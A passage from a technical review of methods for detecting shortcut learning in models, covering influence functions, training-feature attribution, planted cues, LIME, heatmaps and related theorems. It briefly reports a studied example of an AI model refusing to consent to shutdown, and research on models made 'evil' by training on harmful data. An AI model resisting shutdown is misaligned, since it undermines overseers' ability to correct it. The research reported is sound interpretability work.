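| Ordinary MNLI examples | 0.65 |

HANS alone reveals a shortcut only through a pattern of wrong answers across many examples. If a model rejects an overlapping pair, its HANS score doesn't show whether overlap influenced that answer. Researchers can compute the coefficient for each answer, and it was just as high when the model answered "non-entailment". Han and colleagues infer that the model still recognized the overlap in those cases. They also infer from the lower coefficient for ordinary examples that the model depends less on overlap there.

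However, the coefficient may measure how closely training pairs resemble the test pair rather than how much the model relies on overlap. Training examples tend to have a large influence if the model processes them much like the test input. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap will often resemble it, while ordinary MNLI pairs have less overlap. A competent model might show the same pattern, because it would need pairs that share words to learn that word order matters. That would also explain why the coefficient was the same for both answers.

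Another experiment has the same ambiguity. Han and colleagues negated the hypotheses of the entailed HANS examples, so that "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, while a similar coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. They interpret this as two shortcuts competing. But adding "not" also makes the test input more similar to training examples with negation, whether or not the model uses a shortcut.

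Han and colleagues warn that finding a cue in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. A possible test is to compute the coefficient for the version of BERT that McCoy and colleagues retrained with HANS-like sentences, which no longer fails on HANS. If the coefficient were still about 3.3, it could not be a measure of the shortcut.

The coefficient also requires someone to name a cue first. A person could notice overlap by reading the influential examples, but would have to ignore their unrelated topics.

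### Highlighting words in training examples

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced training-feature attribution, a method meant to make the shared cue easier to see. It first finds the training examples that influence an answer, then highlights the words in those examples that give them their influence. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word of the training example.

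Highlighting words in influential training examples avoids a problem with HANS pairs, in which every hypothesis word also appears in the premise. Influential training examples usually contain both shared and unshared words, so an investigator can see whether the highlights fall mostly on the shared ones. For example, one influential training example for a HANS pair about a banker in a tall building has the premise "The red oak tree" and the hypothesis "Red oak yeah". Highlights on "red" and "oak", but not on "yeah", would suggest that the model relies on word overlap.

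The method can also reveal a cue that is missing from the test input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with pictures of sheep and cows. The researchers added a red square only to the training pictures of sheep. Highlighting parts of a misclassified test picture could not reveal the square, because the test picture didn't contain it. But the training pictures that most influenced the misclassification were of sheep with the square.

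Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the method on two known cues. One was the rating, such as "8/10", that appears in some IMDB film reviews. They first confirmed that BERT uses these ratings by reversing them, which changed its answer for 34 of 100 test reviews. A method succeeded on a review if the method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. For HANS, they looked at sentence pairs that BERT had wrongly labeled as entailed, and a method succeeded if the top word in the training example appeared in both of that example's sentences.

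They found relevant training examples either by using a variant of influence functions or by choosing the examples whose BERT representations were closest to that of the test input.

| Method | IMDB ratings | Overlap on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient, test input only | 64.0% | |
| Integrated gradients, test input only | 78.0% | |
| Influential examples, all words weighted equally | 0.0% | 32.0% |
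| Influential examples, gradient | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Influential examples, integrated gradients | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| Similar examples, gradient | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Similar examples, integrated gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |

Another version trained a simple classifier to distinguish the most relevant training examples from the least relevant ones by their words. On IMDB, it succeeded for 99% of reviews when relevance was measured by similarity, but only 48% when it was measured by influence. Some combinations did worse than highlighting words in the test review itself, and an investigator who didn't already know the cue would not know which combination to trust.

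On HANS, the highlights contributed less than the rates suggest. With influential examples, they raised the rate by only six to eight points over weighting all words equally. The rates with similar examples are much higher, but the paper doesn't report this comparison for them. HANS pairs have complete overlap, so the training examples most similar to them probably have high overlap too, and even a randomly chosen word from those examples might often appear in both sentences.

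### New cues in hate speech and yes/no questions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for unknown cues. They trained BERT to label tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, and examined its mistakes. Reading influential tweets didn't help them find a cue. Highlighting words in the test tweets pointed to punctuation and common words like "you" and "the", while training-feature attribution pointed to "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

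They then masked these words in tweets and checked whether the model's label changed. Masking "white" changed the label in 33.3% of cases, and masking the other words and punctuation marks changed it in 5.0% to 13.6%. Masking a random word changed it in only 1.8%, so the model uses these cues. It is less clear whether all of them are shortcuts. "White trash" is an insult, so a competent model should also react when half of the phrase is masked. "!" and ":" are more likely to be shortcuts because they are weak evidence of whether a tweet is offensive.

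The other new finding concerned BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. For a question of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training examples often had the same form. The researchers tested the model by rewording such questions rather than masking words. Changing the question to "Is X and Y the same?" should not affect the answer, but 10% of the model's answers changed. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% changed.

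The second result shows a serious weakness, since most answers stayed the same even when rewording reversed the question's meaning. The model may have relied too little on the question. The influential examples, which led Pezeshkpour and colleagues to this useful test, had suggested that the model depended on the question's exact form. If it had, rewording the question should have changed many answers. The researchers also note that this form of question is not associated with either answer in the data, so it doesn't fit their own definition of an artifact.

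### Nine students search for inserted words

To find out whether people can use these methods, Pezeshkpour and colleagues inserted cues into IMDB's training reviews. The cues were neutral adjectives, common first names or pronouns associated with positive or negative reviews. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models tried to identify the cues. Each student did three tasks, each with a different method and type of cue, and saw explanations for ten reviews that the model had misclassified. They could also write their own inputs and see the model's answers.

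| Explanation shown | Cues identified | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlights in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlights in influential training examples | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Influential examples without highlights were almost useless. Most students gave up early, probably because film reviews are long and they had to guess which part mattered. The difference between the two kinds of highlights is less certain, since only nine students took part and methods were randomly paired with types of cue. Students also tried more inputs when they had highlights in training examples, so some of the benefit may have come from their own behavioral tests.

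The study's design also favored highlights. The researchers told the students that they were looking for specific words, and all the cues were words, so the study doesn't show whether people could recognize a relation like overlap. It also had no comparison group without explanations, which would have shown how many cues students could find just by trying inputs.

### Dependence on HANS

Attribution starts from one of the model's answers, so to find a shortcut, someone has to choose an answer that the shortcut affected. Both studies that found the overlap shortcut by instance attribution used test examples from HANS, which McCoy and colleagues had built because they already suspected this shortcut. The coefficient that Han and colleagues measured was only a fifth as high on ordinary MNLI examples as on HANS. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say their method's biggest limitation is that it needs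 a good set of test examples, and that building one is the hardest part.

Ravuru and Srivastava found the overlap shortcut without HANS, but they relied on statistics and behavioral tests rather than attribution. They used HANS only afterward, to measure whether their corrections worked.

### Instance attribution for large models

Influence functions initially required too much computation for large language models because they use the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it would contain a billion billion numbers. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a compact approximation to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They also highlighted the words that made a training text influential, much as training-feature attribution does.

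In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and asks to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. But a text's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases were in the opposite order. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training data, so they may have missed more influential texts.

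Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all the pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 365 million passages. BM25, an old keyword search method, was better than their own method, TrackStar, at finding passages that state a fact. But training the model a little more on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer more than training it on BM25's. Many of TrackStar's passages did not contain the fact and only reinforced general expectations, for example about which names are common. A reader who judged the passages by how relevant they looked would therefore have preferred BM25, even though its passages had less effect on the model's answers.

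A more direct test is to remove a property from the training data and check that the model no longer learns it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion words or word pieces. For instance, they removed every sentence with a reflexive like "himself" and confirmed that the resulting model was worse at telling "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt herself". They then counted how many of the ten sentences that most influenced the original model contained the property.

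For the largest model, the best methods reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives and at most 35% for facts. Keyword search found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tasks. Many of the remaining influential sentences were still relevant in some way, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for a reflexive.

For reflexives, these results also depended on comparing a sentence's influence on the correct answer with its influence on a nearly identical wrong one. To make that comparison, an investigator has to know which property to vary, as when building a challenge set. Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that a training example can score high because of another feature that occurs together with the property, which is the same problem as with overlap in HANS.

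The related study *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to look for sentences that teach a grammatical rule without directly illustrating it. Removing the most influential of these lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so influence scores can help find useful evidence that a search for examples of the rule would miss.

Researchers have also made the estimates more accurate. *MAGIC* (2025) computes the exact effect of small changes in the weight of each training example by following them through the whole training process. It predicts the results of retraining almost perfectly. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation takes about as much computation as training the model, but one calculation can predict the effect of removing any part of the data. Methods that need less computation still have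 problems with accuracy. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting examples.

Even with a more accurate estimate, the investigator still doesn't know what the influential examples have in common. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) address this in *Concept Influence* by measuring influence on a concept inside the model rather than on one answer. They studied models that had become "evil" after training on data such as bad medical advice. One model answered a question about revenge with violent suggestions that also mentioned privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions identified training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the new method identified data with themes like criminality and conspiracy theories.

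Kowal and colleagues confirmed the rankings by retraining the models without the highest-scoring examples. This made the models less evil, and their method reduced the trait more than ordinary influence functions did. A much simpler method, which only checks how strongly each example activates the concept, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 1,160 seconds. It worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed when the harmful data consisted of faulty math solutions. The investigator must choose the concept beforehand in all the versions that use one, so they can trace a suspected trait to its source but can't reveal a trait that nobody suspects.

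## Planted shortcuts as a test of attribution methods

When attribution methods disagree about a model's answer, the highlights alone don't show which method is right. Bastings and colleagues give the example of a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One method gives the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word in a review, two others give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with praise could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method used.

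Researchers have tried to settle such disagreements by comparing the highlights with the words people consider important, but that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They have also altered the input according to the scores and measured how much the model's output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this second test can be unfair, because a method may do better simply by leaving more information in the altered input.

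If researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and confirm that the model relies on it, they know which words a faithful attribution method should highlight. Du and colleagues planted a quotation mark in a small-scale test, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted words that students had to find. Bastings and colleagues developed a general procedure and used it to compare the main feature attribution methods.

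### Three kinds of planted cue

The planted cues are made of tokens that never occur in the original data. A token is a word or part of a word that the model treats as a unit. In the invented examples below, the two labels are 0 and 1.

| Cue | Rule | Text that gets label 0 | Text that keeps its original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1. | a #0 moving film | a moving film |
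| Token in context | The same rule applies, but only if a third token, "contoken", is also present. | a #0 moving contoken film | a #0 moving film |
| Ordered pair | Whichever of "#0" and "#1" comes first determines the label. | a #0 moving #1 film | a #0 moving film |

The two-token cues imitate natural shortcuts like the rating "3 out of 10", in which the number 3 means little by itself.

To plant a cue, Bastings and colleagues copied random texts from a dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's meaning. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted only one of the two tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token would not be enough to predict the label.

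The researchers planted each cue in three datasets: short sentences from film reviews (SST2), full reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. On each of the nine resulting datasets, they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the cues. On new texts that all contained the cue, every model trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right. Models trained only on the original data got 50% right, so nothing else in those texts could have indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

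Neither check shows that a model needs both tokens of a two-token cue. With the ordered pair, a model that looked only at the first token would also get every test text right. The training data includes lone tokens, which should discourage this rule, but the test texts include none, so they can't show whether a model uses it.

### Precision and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues score each method in two ways. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. Mean rank is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find all the cue's tokens.

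Suppose the cue is an ordered pair, so k is 2. In one review, a method ranks the two tokens first and second. In another, it ranks one of them first and the other eighth. Precision is 2/2 in the first review and 1/2 in the second, or 0.75 on average. The lower-ranked token of the pair has rank 2 in the first review and rank 8 in the second, so the mean rank is 5.

### LIME and the gradient

One of the methods they compared is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier. It needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs:

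1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed or replaced by a placeholder.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is higher the more it resembles the original.
4. Find the simple sum that best predicts the classifier's output from the words present in each copy.

In symbols, LIME chooses the sum g that makes

Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

as small as possible. Here f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, and π(z) is the weight of that copy. Each word adds a fixed amount to g if it is present, and that amount is the word's attribution. LIME also limits how many words g may use, to keep the explanation readable.

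Suppose a classifier gives label 1 a probability of 1 if a text contains both "#1" and "contoken", and 0.5 otherwise. With equal weights on the four combinations of the two tokens, the best-fitting linear model gives each token a score of 0.25. LIME correctly highlights both tokens, but its scores wrongly suggest that either one alone would raise the probability.

The other methods use the gradient, which contains one number for every number in a token's embedding. To rank tokens, a researcher has to reduce these to a single score. Suppose the gradient for a token is (3, −4) and its embedding is (4, 3):

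| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L2 norm | √(3² + 4²) | 5 |
| Mean | (3 − 4) / 2 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 | 0 |

The norms measure how sensitive the output is to the token, regardless of direction. Positive and negative parts can cancel in the mean and in gradient times input, so a token the model is very sensitive to may score near zero. But gradient times input, unlike the norms, can indicate whether a token counts for or against the answer.

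### Opposite results for BERT and LSTMs

Each cell in the next table gives the lowest and highest precision among the three datasets. Integrated gradients uses a placeholder token as its baseline here, and LIME uses 3,000 copies of each text.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
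| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 |
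| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

(Random scores would give a precision of 0.10 or less.)

For BERT, the L2 norm reaches at least 0.99 on seven of the nine datasets, while gradient times input never exceeds 0.59. For the LSTM, gradient times input finds every single-token cue, and the L2 norm does poorly on token pairs. A developer who tested the methods only on an LSTM with single-token cues would have chosen gradient times input and then missed most of the cues in BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that pass information on unchanged.

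The LSTM's precision of about 0.5 on pairs means that the L2 norm usually finds one of the two tokens, but the other is often far down the list. In SST2 sentences, which average 20 tokens, the mean rank for ordered pairs is 15, compared with 17 for random scores. Precision can also make a method look worse than it is. On single tokens in Wikipedia comments, the L2 norm has a precision of only 0.37 for the LSTM, but the mean rank is 2, so anyone who read a few highlights would see the cue.

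Settings that users might overlook had a large effect on precision. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients had the same precision for BERT as gradient times input, to two decimals, on all nine datasets. Increasing the number of perturbed copies of each input from 100 to 1,000 raised LIME's precision for BERT on single tokens in Wikipedia comments from 0.67 to 0.98.

In tests by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, gradient methods found single tokens planted in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues blame this low rate on the earlier tests' use of the mean, but that can be only part of the reason, because the mean gradient found such tokens 41% of the time in their own tests.

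Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for finding simple token cues in BERT. For a model of unknown type, LIME looks like the safer choice, because its precision with these settings never fell below 0.59 for either model. But all the results come from one training run per model. Fine-tuned BERT models can differ greatly from run to run in how they handle HANS, and how well attribution methods work on them might vary as much.

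The planted cues were also easier to find than natural ones, because they predicted the label perfectly and were not correlated with any other word in the text. In real data, cues often occur together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally accurate models can rely on different features in a correlated group, so a ranking that is right for one model may be wrong for another.

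### Cues that the user does not know

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer with a real model has to recognize the cue among the highlighted tokens. "#0" would be easier to spot than a common word like "not".

LIME has exposed at least one shortcut that nobody had planted. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on the usual test. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier scored only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of the unhelpful words scored 69.0% on those pages but did worse on the usual test. The highlights were easy to interpret because these words plainly have nothing to do with religion.

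The same researchers also planted a cue in photos. They trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students without mentioning the snow.

| | Before seeing explanations | After seeing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

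LIME's highlights clearly helped, but the cue was not hard to guess. Nearly half of the students had thought of it from the photos alone, which included a husky in snow that the model had labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had labeled a husky. Someone checking a real model might not have mistakes that make the shortcut so easy to spot.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognize dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class. They counted a model as using the cue if adding it to other images changed the answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and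 as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heatmap, which highlight parts of an image the way feature attribution highlights words. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it computes the gradient. If a model uses the tag, the correct map highlights only the tag. They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical, values above 0.75 count as high and those between 0.2 and 0.4 count as weak.

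| Similarity to a map that highlights only the cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal model, image with a tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands, model uses the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Dogs, model uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal model, image with a tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
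| Dogs, model uses the blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The heatmaps point to the tag fairly well if the user knows about it and examines an image that contains it. They hardly reveal the blur, even when the user knows to look for it in a blurred image.

To simulate a user who does not know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues took images without any cue and compared the heatmaps from models with and without the shortcut. If the maps look alike, the user can't detect the shortcut from them. For models trained on hands with the tag, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown cue, but on their own scale, values below 0.4 mean that the maps look quite different. Whether a user could have detected the shortcut from this difference depends on how much the maps of two normal models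 differ, and they don't make that comparison.

### False alarms

The table above also shows that heatmaps for normal models, which ignore the tag, still resemble a map that highlights only the tag. For dogs, the plain gradient pointed to the tag slightly more clearly in models that ignored it (0.76) than in models that used it (0.71). A user checking for the tag could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal model relies on it.

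The similarity measure may exaggerate this problem. A map that highlights only a small tag is blank almost everywhere, so any map with few highlights could resemble it. Still, I see no reason in the figures to treat a highlighted tag as proof that the model uses it. A more direct test is to add the tag to other images and check whether the model's answers change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues determined which models were normal.

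They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew which cues the model might be using.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, cues unknown | Normal model, cues known | Model with a shortcut, cues unknown | Model with a shortcut, cues known |
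|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(Each figure is the median rating.)

Participants who did not know the cues never clearly rejected a model with a shortcut. But SmoothGrad and TCAV made them more cautious about these models, while their median rating of normal models stayed at 4. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both kinds of model, so they made people distrust models in general rather than helping them find the shortcut.

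Only participants who knew the cues and saw results from TCAV gave models with a shortcut a median rating below 3. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines with example images. It therefore works best for someone who already suspects the hospital tag and can collect images with tags. In the separate tests on X-rays, it produced no false alarms but did not detect the blur.

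Influence functions depend on prior knowledge in a different way, because the user had to choose a test image with the tag. For such an image, they ranked more tagged training images near the top if the model used the shortcut. Han and colleagues similarly had to use HANS examples to find word overlap. One common check counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. It would have been misleading here, because this share rose when the model had a shortcut.

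### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people cannot see it. They also object to the similarity measure. On small pictures of simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for showing a known cue, while a perfect heatmap would have scored 1. The gap is so small that the measure cannot show much about a method, at least on pictures like these.

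Their alternative replaces the human user with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 image models that used it and 100 that did not. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from. The explanation method's score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where chance is 50%.

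The most demanding test uses pictures that lack the cue and whose class is unrelated to it. The table gives results for two picture sets, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects in a room). Concept extraction identifies which predefined properties, such as shape, a model represents internally.

| Pictures and cue | Integrated gradients | Influential training examples | Concept extraction |
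|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 59% | 86% | 58% |
| dSprites, stripe | 69% | 83% | 60% |
| dSprites, noise | 61% | 71% | 65% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 62% | 56% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 100% | 84% | 64% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98% | 65% | 57% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always tell from the heatmaps which models had a shortcut, even though a person would probably notice nothing unusual in them. This result contradicts the claim that explanations of ordinary images contain no useful information. However, it does not give a developer a way to find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from 70 models that all had the same planted cue, and a developer who could train such models would already know what to look for. The cue was unknown only in that it was missing from the images being explained.

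The classifier may also have detected some other effect of training on altered pictures, rather than reliance on the cue. A stricter test would train it on models that use the stripe and try it on models that use the square. If it still succeeded, explanations might contain a sign of shortcuts that does not depend on a particular cue.

### A theorem about attribution scores

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to the search for shortcuts. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model's output responds to small changes in one feature, such as the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray. The investigator sees only the attribution scores and may use any rule to draw a conclusion from them. The rule's sensitivity is its worst-case success rate across possible models that respond to the feature, and its specificity is its worst-case success rate across those that don't.

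For methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, the theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Guessing does equally well. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives 1 + 0.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and follow other simple patterns outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy this, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

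The earlier saturation example showed that two models can get the same score although only one responds to small changes. A score can also mislead about the direction of the response. Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Its output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 as the input reaches 2. Completeness gives the input a score of 1, because the output has risen by 1 overall. The positive score suggests that the output would rise if the input were raised further, but it would fall. A model whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1 gets the same score, and its output would rise.

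The plain gradient gets the direction right here, but it is guaranteed to work only for small enough changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether changing a feature by up to 10% of its range would affect the output unusually strongly, and whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

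This is consistent with the high precision that some of the same methods reached on planted tokens, because removing "#0" from a text is a large change and the models in those tests had learned a very strong cue.

Attribution methods show a similar weakness when applied to a language model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for 116 features with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features. The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with how much a feature mattered, but had no reliable relation to the direction of its effect.

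Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs their alternative, testing the model on altered inputs, would take. For a single feature, they prove that a simple test with n random changes never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

1 − ( 1 − 2ε / (Lδ) )ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the largest change in the feature, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, then 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

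The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels that may matter only in combination, the test needs about 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity of 90%. The investigator also has to specify the watermark in advance. The test can confirm or rule out a suspected cue, but trying every possible group of pixels or words would be impractical.

### Unusual predictions in image-text classifiers

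Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, tested methods in a setting where the user does not have to name the cue. They built classifiers on Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images and text. One task was to recognize handwritten digits, each paired with a short text record. A small marker in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0 in 2% of the training examples, and in a separate experiment, a line beginning "Site:" revealed the answer in 2% of the texts. The other task was to classify chest X-rays with reports as normal or abnormal, and a hospital marker indicated "abnormal" in 6% of cases.

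Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), combines attribution with behavioral tests:

1. Generative models edit the image and the text until the classifier's answer changes.
2. CMA restores the original image alone, then the original text alone, and measures how far each moves the classifier back toward its first answer. The part of the change that neither explains by itself counts as an interaction.
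3. It compares these three numbers with those for a reference group of inputs and flags unusual cases for a person to review.

The person can then look at the edits to see what changed the answer. In one example, removing the corner marker changed the answer from 0 to 7, the digit in the picture.

Hasić and colleagues compared the methods on examples where the classifier had followed the cue against the other evidence. In the table below, detection is the AUC for separating these examples from ordinary ones by how unusual their scores are, so 0.5 is chance. Location is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the highlighted or edited region and the actual cue.

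| Method | Detection, digits | Detection, X-rays | Location, corner marker | Location, "Site:" line | Location, hospital marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | | | |
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

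(KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP, and MM-SHAP and InterSHAP compare the contributions of image and text. InterSHAP does not locate cues.)

InterSHAP detected the shortcuts as well as CMA did, so CMA's main advantage is that its edits also show where the cue is. Gradient times input failed to locate either image marker, which is consistent with its poor results on BERT.

Hasić and colleagues also counted false alarms. When CMA flagged inputs in the most unusual 10% relative to the reference group, it caught every example with an image marker and 73.8% of those with the "Site:" line, without flagging any ordinary input. A looser threshold of 20% caught 81.0% of the "Site:" examples but also flagged 4.4% of ordinary digits and 6.7% of ordinary X-rays. The false alarm rates are very uncertain because the test used only 15 ordinary digits and 10 ordinary X-rays. A method that wrongly flagged 10%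 of X-rays in the long run would flag none of ten about a third of the time.

CMA could point to an unknown cue because the planted cues were rare and shifted the balance between image and text. Hasić and colleagues warn that it may miss common shortcuts, since predictions based on them would look typical. Negation words in SNLI are a cue of this kind, because a model that relied on them would do so in a large share of its contradiction predictions.

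## Actor names in film reviews traced through a model's components

An attribution method that highlights "eastwood" in a film review shows at most that the name affected the model's answer, not how the model used it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) looked for the model components that carry such a name's effect. They inserted the names themselves, so they knew the cue and had measured its effect before they searched for those components.

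### A cue in 72 reviews

Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of film reviews in which some actors' names go with positive reviews and others with negative ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model that reads text from left to right, to classify the reviews. Only 72 of the 24,862 reviews, or 0.3%, were planted. Their paper also gives this share as 0.03% in one place, but that would be only about seven reviews. The texts that Bastings and colleagues planted made up a much larger share of their training data, one sixth.

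To find out whether GPT-2 had learned the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues put the names into reviews of the opposite sentiment. They call the resulting loss the anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC):

ACAC = accuracy on the original reviews − accuracy on the same reviews with misleading names

As a made-up example, suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. Then the name of an actor with positive associations is put in the negative reviews, and the name of one with negative associations in the positive reviews, and the classifier gets only 57 right. Its ACAC is the drop in accuracy, 33 percentage points. A competent classifier would have an ACAC close to zero, because an actor's name does not change what the reviewer thought of the film.

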